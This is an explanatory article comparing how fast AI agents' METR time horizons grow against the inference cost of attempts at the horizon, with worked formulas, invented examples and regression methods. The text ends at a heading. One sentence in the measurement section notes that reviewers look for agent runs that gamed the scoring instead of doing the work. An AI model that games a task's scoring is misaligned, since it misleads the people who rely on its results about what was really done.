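# Is AI capability growing faster than its cost? Comparing the doubling times of inference cost and task horizon

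## The two trends and the question they raise

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, running commands and reading the results until it submits an answer or its budget runs out. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation in Berkeley, tracks how capable these agents are with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model on a task. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and there is reason to think that the cost of running agents on tasks at their horizon has too. Comparing the two growth rates can show whether AI work is getting cheaper or more expensive relative to the human work it could replace.

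Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded figures for the task horizon. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 (March 2023) reached 4 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) about 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) about 12 hours. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that over seven years models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Developers also made models much more efficient over those years, so the cost grew by less than the product of those two numbers, though it is harder to say how much it did grow.

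### How METR measures a time horizon

The measurement starts with people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some examples, with the time a human needs:

- 3 seconds: pick the shell script out of four file names
- 9 minutes: find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation
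- 56 minutes: write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples
- 8 hours: make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips

Professionals with an average of about five years' experience were timed on most of these tasks. On most of the longer ones, they could earn bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits quantities spread over a wide range. For example, the geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Where METR had no reliable human time, its researchers estimated one, most often for the longest tasks. The larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Of the 31 estimated to take eight hours or more, only 5 had measured human times (METR, 2026).

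Then the agents attempt the same tasks. METR gives each model a scaffold, the software that provides tools and runs the model step by step. It launches six independent runs per task (Kwa and colleagues did about eight), each with a time limit and a token limit, called the token budget. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the run succeeds when it meets a threshold set at human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the work.

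Finally METR fits a curve of success against task length for each agent. The formula of Kwa and colleagues is

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)),

where p is the probability of success, t the length of the task, and σ the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at x = 0. The fit supplies h and β. When a task is exactly as long as h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, which makes h the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To get the 80% horizon, one reads off the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

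Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so success falls fairly gradually as tasks get longer. If the gap is fivefold, the formula gives an agent a little over a one-in-three chance at a task twice as long as its horizon, and about one in eight at a task ten times as long. Even among tasks near the horizon, the success rate varies from task to task. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of measurements, that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

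The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, but it does not report exact running times because they vary so much with the provider and setup. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. This matters for cost because a customer can buy a thousand times as much agent work without any change in the horizon.

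The human times used to measure task horizon come from METR's testers, who start each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of a newcomer's time, and an employer who compares an agent's cost with the wages of an experienced employee should expect a less favorable result for the agent.

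The longest horizons in the series are uncertain. Lee points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and so left little evidence for an upper limit. By May 2026 METR had marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that suite. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On Lee's figures, the frontier crossed most of that easier range between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (December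 2024, about 40 minutes), so some of the growth in measured horizons over that period probably overstates the models' improvement.

METR has since extended its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The horizon trend is best read as a trend for well-specified work that a program can check.

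### What an attempt costs

Companies that sell access to language models mostly charge by the token, with one price for text the model reads and a higher price for text it writes, including any reasoning it produces before it answers. The cost of an attempt is the number of tokens read times their price, plus the number written times theirs.

For agents, input tokens can make up most of the cost. A simple scaffold sends the model the full record of its work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has processed about 5 million input tokens in total. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million, that input costs about $10. Doubling the number of steps raises the cost to about $40, because the model processes the record twice as many times, and the record is on average twice as long.

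Two practices reduce this cost. Scaffolds can cut or summarise old parts of the record. Providers also cache text, storing the results of computation on text the model has already processed and charging less when that text is repeated. With a 90% discount on the repeated text, the $10 in the example falls to a little over $1. The agent does the same work in both cases, so a dollar figure for an agent's run means little unless the reader knows the prices and caching used.

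Each additional attempt at a task adds to the cost. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a customer would need two attempts per success on average, and some way of telling which one had worked. That calculation is too simple, because the GPT-5 agent failed all six attempts on a third of the tasks. The cost at the horizon, c, is the inference cost of a single attempt at a task whose length equals the model's time horizon, so it is lower than the price of a finished and checked piece of work.

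Training costs differ from inference costs because a developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over everyone who uses the model. If training cost $500 million and customers ran 5 billion tasks, the training cost per task would be 10 cents, and with twice as many tasks it would be 5 cents. But an attempt that uses $10 of inference uses another $10 the next time. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, says the split matters because developers can only raise inference spending so far before the AI costs too much to be useful. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that harder tasks often inherently take more steps, so even a model trained to solve them needs expensive inference each time.

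### Doubling times and Ord's question

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. A shorter doubling time means faster growth. Suppose that in one year the horizon of the best models goes from 1 hour to 8 hours, and the cost of attempting a task at the horizon goes from $10 to $40. The horizon has doubled three times in 12 months, so its doubling time is 4 months. The cost has doubled twice, so its doubling time is 6 months. Each attempt costs more, but the cost of doing an hour's worth of human work has fallen from $10 to $5. METR's estimates of the horizon's actual doubling time range from about seven months for the whole period since 2019 to about three months for models since 2024.

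In December 2025, Ord asked how the "hourly" cost of AI agents was changing over time. He defined hourly cost as c/h, the cost at the horizon divided by the horizon in human hours. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of about two hours, so its hourly cost is half the cost of attempting a two-hour task. Ord had found that people's guesses about the trend differed wildly. Some assumed that the cost of a run had stayed about the same, which would mean the hourly cost was falling rapidly as horizons grew. Others assumed that the cost of a run was also growing exponentially.

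Ord reasoned that if the length of tasks the best agents can do triples each year and the cost of doing them also triples, the cost of agents relative to people stays the same. If the cost grows more slowly than the horizon, agents get cheaper compared with people. If it grows faster, they get more expensive, and part of the progress on METR's chart comes from rising spending. He compared that last case to Formula 1, which shows what cars can do but not what people would use for everyday driving.

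People extend METR's trend line to forecast when AI will be able to do a day's, a week's or a year's worth of an engineer's work. If hourly costs are rising, a model may become able to do the week-long task on schedule but still cost more than the engineer, which would delay the economic effects until prices fell. Rising costs would also matter for governance. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that relying on inference compute would, among other things, make the first human-level systems more expensive and reduce the number of copies of each new model that developers could run at once. METR has since proposed a measure in dollars, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a human and an agent achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial of it.

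Rising costs may not be a problem if the work is worth more. A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this point with Ord and interpreted OpenAI as claiming that the value its models deliver grows exponentially along with their costs. Hourly cost doesn't account for this, because using it means assuming that an hour of a long task is worth no more than an hour of a short one. This seems a reasonable starting assumption, since a human engineer also charges about eight times as much for eight hours as for one.

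Ord expected the question to be easy to answer. He asked METR for the cost of running its tests on each model, planning to plot it against release date, but METR told him the figures were unsuitable. Its headline horizons are meant to show the best a model can do at any price, so it runs agents until they reach a plateau, where more inference compute hardly raises success, and it accepts spending more than needed to get there. The total was just enough to reach the plateau for some models and many times more than enough for others. Ord instead used a chart METR had published of performance against cost, which he took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising.

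Greenblatt, who writes for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in February 2026, arguing that bigger tasks naturally take more computation, just as they take people more hours. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog's copy of his post suggested that it should be easy to check whether inference costs on the METR tasks double faster than the horizon does. That check would answer Ord's question only if it used the cost at the horizon, because METR's total spend could double quickly just because its staff allowed more tokens.

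## What the comparison can and cannot tell

### The formulas

The proposed check takes a few lines of algebra. Let h₀ and c₀ be the horizon and the cost at the horizon on some starting date, and let t be the time since then (in METR's formula, t was the length of a task). If both grow exponentially, with doubling times T_h and T_c, then

h = h₀ · 2^(t/T_h)

c = c₀ · 2^(t/T_c)

Dividing c by h gives the hourly cost:

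c/h = (c₀/h₀) · 2^(t(1/T_c − 1/T_h))

Hourly cost therefore also changes exponentially. If T_c is shorter than T_h, hourly cost doubles every T_h·T_c/(T_h − T_c) days. If T_c is longer, hourly cost halves every T_h·T_c/(T_c − T_h) days.

The cost ratio is the hourly cost divided by the human wage for the same work. If the wage is constant, the ratio is proportional to the hourly cost, which gives Ord's three cases: the ratio falls if T_c is longer than T_h, stays constant if they are equal, and rises if T_c is shorter. If the doubling times are equal and an agent costs a tenth as much as a person on one-hour tasks, its successors will also cost a tenth as much on one-week tasks. If T_c is shorter and both trends last long enough, work at the horizon will eventually cost more than human labour, however cheap it was at the start.

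A wage that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so wage growth changes the outcome only if T_c and T_h are almost equal.

The two doubling times also give the cost elasticity across generations, which is T_h/T_c. Over a period t, the horizon doubles t/T_h times and the cost doubles t/T_c times, and the elasticity is the number of cost doublings per horizon doubling. At an elasticity of 1, cost and horizon grow at the same rate. At 1.5, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the cost by about 2.8. The elasticity within one model measures how much more that model costs to run on a longer task, and it can differ a lot from the elasticity across generations.

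The two doubling times can be compared only if both trends follow the same models. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026), a study of AI models on robot tasks, the rate at which models completed subtasks doubled every 45.4 days on the fitted trend, and the cost per subtask halved every 23.2 days. The study warns against looking at either trend alone, because fast models often had high inference costs and cheap ones were often slow. The two trends therefore don't show that the same models became both faster and cheaper. Likewise, if the task horizon comes from the most capable model at each date and the inference cost from the cheapest, the two doubling times describe different models.

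### Why the starting level matters

Suppose the horizon doubles every 131 days and the cost at the horizon every 100 days. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The elasticity across generations is 1.31, and hourly cost doubles every 131 × 100 / 31 ≈ 423 days. If an agent's work now costs 5% of the human wage, the ratio has to grow 20-fold to reach parity with human labour. That is about 4.3 doublings, or five years. In general, for a starting cost ratio r₀,

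time to parity = log₂(1/r₀) · T_h·T_c/(T_h − T_c)

At the same two growth rates, the answer depends heavily on r₀:

| Cost ratio at the start | Doublings needed | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.6 | 8.8 years |
| 5% | 4.3 | 5.0 years |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.2 years |

All three agents are getting less competitive at the same speed, but an employer could still save money with any of them today. An agent can also be getting more competitive while still costing more than a human. If the doubling times were swapped, so that the cost doubled every 131 days and the horizon every 100, the cost ratio would halve every 423 days. An agent that started at four times the human wage would still take more than two years to reach parity. Growth rates show the direction of change, but judging whether an agent is affordable also requires a starting level.

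The result is also sensitive to the doubling times. If T_c were 115 days instead of 100, the agent that starts at 5% would take about 11 years to reach parity, and at 90 days it would take about three and a half. Even the five-year figure requires a large extrapolation of both trends. A two-hour horizon would grow to about 31,000 hours, or more than 15 years of full-time work, and at a wage of $100 an hour the price of one attempt would rise from $10 to about $3 million. The formula is therefore more useful for describing the current rate of change than for forecasting a date.

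Starting levels vary widely between models. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for agents, the cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest pass rate. This 44-fold gap is equivalent to more than six years of change at the invented rates. GPT-5.6 Sol, also a strong model, cost about a sixth as much to run as Astra. These figures are estimates from token counts and list prices, and they are averages per solved task, not costs at each model's horizon. Still, they suggest that the choice of model can move the parity date by more than any plausible error in the wage.

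The wage is also uncertain. METR pays the people it times on its tasks $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, or $75 to $250 in total, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Ord used $120 an hour for human labor. An agent that costs $10 per human-hour has a cost ratio of 13% at a wage of $75 and 4% at $250.

The same paper notes that METR paid bonuses for speed and averaged only the successful attempts, which makes its measured task lengths shorter than the time a typical person would need. If every length were 20% too short, hourly costs would look 25% too high, but T_h would be the same. Errors that affect every model in the same proportion change the level of the estimates but do not affect the comparison of doubling times.

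Failed attempts have a similar effect. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) defines the expected cost of a correct answer as the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. At the 50% horizon this is 2c, if retries are independent and checking is free. The doubling time is the same as for c, but the agent now breaks even with a person at a cost ratio of 50% instead of 100%. In the example, this moves the break-even date from five years away to a little under four.

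If a model never solves a task, the expected cost is infinite, so Erol and colleagues include a human expert as a fallback. The threshold is the same with this fallback. An employer who lets the agent try once and gives the failures to a person pays c plus, on average, half the human cost of the task, which saves money only if c is less than half the human cost.

### Larger tasks, or more compute for the same work

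In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt distinguishes two reasons why the inference cost of a task might rise. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also take a person more hours, or they may be using more compute for each hour's worth of human work. He uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains from the second.

If an agent costs 1% as much as a person, inference scaling can raise spending per hour of work 100-fold before the agent loses its price advantage, because it raises the cost ratio. Larger tasks have no such limit, since the human cost they replace grows along with the bill and the ratio stays the same. If T_c equals T_h, the bill for a single attempt can grow exponentially for years with no inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense.

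Greenblatt illustrates this with a frontier that shows, on logarithmic axes, the longest time horizon an agent can reach on each budget. The human frontier is a straight line with a slope of 1, because twice the pay buys twice the hours. He expects an agent's curve to start out roughly parallel to the human line, so that its cost is a constant fraction of the human cost, and then to level off as additional compute helps less and less. A more capable model's curve lies a little further to the left, because the model does the same work for less money, and stays straight until a longer horizon.

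Greenblatt labels the data in these charts as fake, so they illustrate what he expects and are not evidence that real models behave this way. He suspected that progress over 2025 mostly looked like his charts, with some exceptions, such as the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought some of the key advances there were probably ways to make good use of much more compute relative to human cost. Ord drew the opposite conclusion from METR's published curves.

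The straight part of the curve depends on the scaffold as well as the model. If a task twice as long takes twice as many steps, a simple scaffold that resends the full record at each step roughly quadruples the input cost, as in the earlier example. The elasticity within the model would then approach 2, and the cost ratio would rise with task length from the start. *The Harness Effect* (2026) finds that a scaffold that manages the record carefully brings the growth back to about linear. Greenblatt's assumption is therefore reasonable if the scaffold is well built.

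Where the curve bends, the reported horizon starts to depend on the evaluator's budget. Greenblatt guesses that in domains where answers are easy to check, there may be a large range in which every eightfold increase in compute doubles the horizon, an elasticity of 3 within one model. In that range, an evaluator who raised the budget eightfold would report twice the horizon and four times the hourly cost with the same model. METR (2026) acknowledges in its proposal for the expenditure horizon that the time horizon doesn't fully specify a budget. The choice of budget matters more if agents are still improving when their cost approaches a person's wages than if they plateau well below that level.

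#### A failed test with a better model

Even with a consistent budget rule, hourly cost at the horizon can rise while customers get a better deal on everything they could already buy. Take two invented models and a wage of $100 an hour:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| Cost at the horizon | $10 | $160 |
| Hourly cost at the horizon | $5 | $10 |
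| Cost ratio at the horizon | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of a two-hour task | $10 | $1.60 |
| Cost ratio on a two-hour task | 5% | 0.8% |

The horizon has grown 8-fold and the cost at the horizon 16-fold, so T_c is shorter than T_h and the comparison makes the newer model look worse. The newer model is still the better choice for a two-hour task. The comparison doesn't show this because the cost at the horizon is the cost of the hardest work a model can do half the time, which differs between models.

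METR (2026) reviews ways to measure agents' ability and describes an alternative that holds the work fixed by dividing the human's cost of reaching a given score by the agent's cost of reaching the same score. This ratio is the same at every score only if the agent's curve is the human curve shifted left or right. The ratio varies in the table, where the newer model's advantage is much larger on the two-hour task than on the 16-hour one. METR also quotes Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a fixed level of capability gets much cheaper over time while frontier performance keeps requiring more spending. Both can be true, but T_c measures only the frontier.

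#### Evidence on what improves between generations

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) come close to testing Greenblatt's suspicion in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They compared frontier models released between spring 2025 and spring 2026 on six benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and cybersecurity. They split the improvement between generations into three parts: reach, the share of tasks a model can solve in at least two separate runs; efficiency, the number of output tokens it needs for those tasks; and reliability, how often it solves them.

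Later models had greater reach on all six benchmarks and better reliability on five. They used significantly fewer output tokens on four. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers compared only tasks that every model could solve, which suggests that the efficiency gains did not look modest just because newer models were solving harder tasks.

This is roughly the shape Greenblatt drew, with curves that extend upward more than they shift left. It doesn't settle the question, because McFadyen and colleagues measured tokens and ranked tasks by how often models solved them, but did not compare the cost of the newly solved tasks with what a person would charge. If a model solves a task that had been out of reach but needs ten times as many tokens per human-hour, McFadyen and colleagues count that as a gain in reach, whereas Greenblatt counts it as inference scaling.

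### Tokens and prices

The cost at the horizon is a number of tokens multiplied by an average price per token, and each can have its own trend. If the number of tokens doubles every T_N days and the price halves every T_P days, then

1/T_c = 1/T_N − 1/T_P

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tokens per attempt double every 100 days, the price per token halves every 250 days, and the horizon doubles every 131 days. T_c is then about 167 days, longer than T_h, so hourly cost falls. The number of tokens per hour of human work still doubles every 423 days, but hourly cost doesn't show this because the price per token falls faster. If prices stopped falling, T_c would drop to 100 days and the cost ratio would start to rise.

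Customers might not care how much computation a task takes, since they pay in dollars. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the trend can continue, or how many agents a given stock of chips can run. Even token counts are only a rough measure of computation, because a large model does more computation per token than a small one.

The price per token can also rise. Epoch AI compared two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold. Each token cost roughly three times as much, so counting tokens alone would overstate the saving.

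The mix of tokens complicates things further. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on coding tasks at low reasoning effort:

| | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

Doubling the cached input would increase the token count by 90% and the bill by 27%, while doubling the output would add less than 4% to the token count and 54% to the bill. At maximum effort, cached input made up 94.4% of the tokens. The token shares imply that the average price per token was about a quarter lower than at low effort, although list prices were identical. The average price can therefore fall simply because agents reread more of their own work.

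The price in c is that of the newest model, so most published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper are unsuitable for T_P, because they follow the price of a fixed level of capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year on the paper's main estimate, while the average list price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7% a year. New models arrived at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, so buyers got more capability for similar money. The average covers models of all kinds, and prices for the models with the longest horizons may have changed differently, but it gives little reason to think that falling list prices were holding down the cost at the horizon over that period.

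List prices may also differ from what customers pay. Large buyers negotiate discounts that aren't public, and Zhu points out that if these discounts grew over the period, actual prices fell faster than list prices. One model in his sample had three different prices at release, depending on the seller.

A T_c longer than T_h would not show what caused the progress. Developers might have trained a model that gets more done with each token or found a way to run the same model on cheaper hardware, or someone might have improved the scaffold. A provider that sold access at a loss to win market share would also lengthen T_c. A T_c shorter than T_h is ambiguous too, because training and inference spending work together. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, helps largely by enabling the model to use longer outputs productively.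 The customer then pays for more tokens, but the earlier model might have failed even with the same spending.

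## How to fit the two doubling times

The comparison requires each model's cost at its task horizon. Benchmark average costs and provider price lists don't give this figure, so an analyst has to estimate it from records of individual runs. Each record needs to include the model, the task, how long the task takes a human, the result, and the cost.

### The procedure

1. Fit a success curve for each model and read off its horizon, h.
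2. For the same model, regress the logarithm of the cost per attempt on the logarithm of task length, and read off the fitted cost at length h. This is c, the cost at the horizon.
3. Regress log₂(c/h) on release date, with one point per model. The slope is the number of times hourly cost doubles per month.
4. Repeat the first three steps on thousands of resampled versions of the data to see how much the slope varies.

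METR fits its success curve by finding the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. The choice of curve matters most for the strongest models, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. The original curve had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve crosses 50% later. Other reasonable curves lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. An analyst should use the same type of curve for every model.

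The cost regression in step 2 is a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log(cost) = a + ε · log(task length)

Here ε is the cost elasticity within the model. Suppose a model's attempts cost $1.20 on 15-minute tasks and $19.20 on four-hour tasks. Cost and length both grow 16-fold, so ε is 1. If the model's horizon is 75 minutes, its cost at the horizon is $6. The regression should include failed attempts, because the customer pays for those too. It should also use the prices at each model's release, or a later price cut will make the model seem cheaper at release than it was.

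A regression on logarithms estimates the typical cost of an attempt, which is lower than the average if a few runs are very expensive. Multiplying the fitted cost by the average ratio of actual to fitted costs roughly corrects for this. The correction changes the trend only if costs vary more from run to run in some generations than in others.

Errors in task length are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4 of a task's true length, and 80% of single human timings are within about a factor of 3. Random errors of this kind make the fitted cost line too flat. If the true lengths ran evenly from 1 minute to 30 hours on a logarithmic scale, errors as large as those in the researchers' guesses would lower the estimated elasticity by about a fifth. If the lengths ran only from 1 to 8 hours, the same errors would lower it by about three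 quarters, because the errors would be larger than the real differences between tasks. An analyst who uses only tasks near the horizon, out of concern that the cost line bends, therefore risks a worse estimate. For a model whose horizon is in the middle of the range, c is still about right, since a regression line always passes through the average of the data. For a recent model with a horizon near the top of the range, a line that is too flat makes c too low, so the cost trend looks slower than it is.

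#### Resampling tasks and models

Kwa and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of their trend with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on new datasets drawn at random from the existing one. They draw task families, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. They note that the errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones gives every model a longer horizon. This shifts the level of the trend but hardly changes its slope, so they are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

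Each bootstrap draw for the hourly cost trend should use the same tasks for all models. Otherwise, the bootstrap will treat errors shared across models as independent, which exaggerates the uncertainty of the slope. METR resamples separately for each model to calculate its interval, which is fine for a single horizon but not for a trend. Each run's cost should also stay with its result, so that a draw with unusually hard tasks affects both h and c.

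Resampling tasks doesn't cover the uncertainty from having few models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, instead resamples models 10,000 times to extend METR's trend, and cautions that the resulting bands leave out uncertainty in the task sample. Resampling both makes sense unless there are very few models. With four, one draw in 64 contains the same model four times, so no slope can be fitted. An ordinary regression interval is the better choice with so few models.

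### What METR's public data contain

METR publishes run-level data for both versions of its task suite. Drew Nguyen and Fithian list the columns they used to re-estimate the horizons: the AI system, the task, the run number, whether the run succeeded, and the human time. None of these columns gives a cost. A statistician who works with METR mentions another field, "human_source", in the discussion under Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. It shows whether a task's length comes from timed people or from an estimate. Moss adds that the data contain only the geometric mean of the human times for each task, so outsiders can't fully model the errors in task length.

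The *Autonomy frontier tracker*, a third-party dashboard built on METR's run file, is indirect evidence that the file also records usage. One view shows tokens used per successful hour, and another shows cost against efficiency. But the dashboard doesn't give a source for these numbers, and the sample of records it displays has columns only for the benchmark, domain, model, release date, human minutes and score. The dollar figures could be METR's own, or the dashboard's creator could have calculated them from list prices.

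The regression needs separate token counts for new input, cached input and output. Cached input can account for most of an agent's tokens but a much smaller share of its cost, as it did for Kimi K3, so pricing every token at the same rate could make the cost estimate wrong by a large factor. It also helps to know each run's token limit. A run that stops at the limit doesn't show what the full run would have cost, and a limit that is too low for newer models would lower their measured horizons and lengthen T_h.

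### A worked example

Take four invented models, released six months apart:

| Month | Horizon (minutes) | Cost at the horizon | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | $2 | $4.00 |
| 6 | 75 | $6 | $4.80 |
| 12 | 190 | $14 | $4.42 |
| 18 | 480 | $40 | $5.00 |

Regressing log₂(h) on the month gives a slope of 0.222 doublings a month, so T_h is 1/0.222, or 4.5 months. The same regression for cost gives 0.236, so T_c is 4.2 months. Since T_c is shorter, hourly cost seems to be rising.

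The slope of log₂(c/h) is 0.014 a month, so hourly cost grows about 12% a year and takes almost six years to double. The 95% interval runs from about −0.022 to 0.050, or from a fall in hourly cost of about 16% a year to a rise of about 50%. Four models aren't enough to tell whether AI work is getting cheaper or more expensive, even though cost and horizon both grow very steadily and the two doubling times look different.

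The interval is wide partly because a regression on four points leaves only two degrees of freedom to estimate the scatter. It therefore extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, compared with about 2 in a large sample. If the trend and the scatter stayed the same, two more models at six-month intervals would narrow it to about 0.002 to 0.026, just enough to exclude zero. Detecting growth of 12% a year would therefore take two and a half years of data.

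### Why one regression is better than two doubling times

If both regressions use the same models and dates, the slope of log₂(c/h) is exactly the cost slope minus the horizon slope: 0.236 − 0.222 = 0.014. The two doubling times therefore give the same central estimate as the regression on the ratio. They don't give its uncertainty, because

Var(s_c − s_h) = Var(s_c) + Var(s_h) − 2 · Cov(s_c, s_h),

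where s_c and s_h are the two slopes. The covariance measures how far their errors move together, and someone who has only two published doubling times and their intervals can't work it out. Suppose each slope has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, the difference has a standard error of 0.028. If they have a correlation of 0.9, it is only 0.009. Looking at whether two published intervals overlap could then miss a clear difference.

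In the worked example there is almost nothing to gain, because the horizons lie nearly on a straight line and most of the scatter comes from the costs. With real data, the errors in c and h should be related, because c is the cost *at h*. If the estimate of h is 1% too high, the estimate of c will be about ε% too high, where ε is the elasticity of c with respect to h, and c/h will be about (ε − 1)% too high. The two errors therefore cancel when ε is 1, while half of the error in h remains when ε is 1.5.

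One of METR's corrections shows how this helps. Until March 2026, METR's fitting method included an unintended penalty on steep curves. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Suppose the last model in the example has its horizon cut by 20%, from 480 minutes to 384. If an analyst leaves its cost at $40, the hourly cost rises from $5 to $6.25 and the slope of the ratio rises from 0.014 to 0.030. If the analyst instead reads the cost off the line again at the new horizon, and the elasticity is 1, the cost falls to $32 and neither the hourly cost nor the slope changes.

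Errors in the human times don't cancel. METR suspects it has overestimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this would lower frontier horizons by about 30% according to one of its methods, though the author can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The correction would change the number of human-hours but not the agent's cost. If the 480-minute horizon in the example were really 336 minutes and the attempt still cost $40, the hourly cost would be $7.14 and the slope would nearly triple, to 0.040. Because the longest tasks matter most for recent models, overestimating their lengths would make hourly cost seem to rise more slowly than it does.

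Using one regression also guarantees that both trends are based on the same models, because the ratio can only be calculated for models with both a cost and a horizon.

### Average cost over a fixed suite

Benchmarks often report the average cost of running a model on all their tasks. Comparing a doubling time calculated from this average with T_h can give the wrong answer about whether cost or task horizon is growing faster.

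Suppose a suite's tasks take people two hours on average. Over a year, the average cost of an attempt rises from $5 to $10, while the best model's horizon grows from 1 hour to 8. The suite still contains the same tasks, so the cost of attempting an hour's worth of human work doubles from $2.50 to $5. Comparing the average cost's doubling time of 12 months with the horizon's of 4 months would wrongly suggest that this hourly cost halves every six months. The growth in average cost should be compared with the growth in the length of the suite's tasks, which is zero.

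If the cost line has the same elasticity in every generation, the average cost over the suite and the cost at the horizon have a simple relationship. With T_s as the doubling time of the suite average,

1/T_c = 1/T_s + ε/T_h

The cost at the horizon rises both because each task costs more and because the tasks at the horizon are longer. In the example, with an elasticity of 1, 1/T_c is 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/3, so T_c is 3 months. The one-hour task costs $2.50 with the older model and the eight-hour task costs $40 with the newer one, a 16-fold increase in a year. T_c is shorter than T_h, although the comparison with the suite average seemed to show the opposite.

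At an elasticity of 1, the suite average grows at the same rate as hourly cost at the horizon, so published averages are still useful if readers compare them with the right number. At a higher elasticity, hourly cost at the horizon grows faster than the suite average because longer tasks cost more per hour. The suite must also stay the same, since adding long tasks raises the average cost even if no model has become more expensive to run.

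Averages have two other weaknesses. A few long tasks can dominate them. At an elasticity of 1, one 30-hour task costs as much as 1,800 one-minute tasks. Also, on tasks far beyond its ability, an older agent may give up early and cheaply, while a newer one keeps working and succeeds. The average cost then rises partly because the newer agent gets more done.

### Failed attempts and retries

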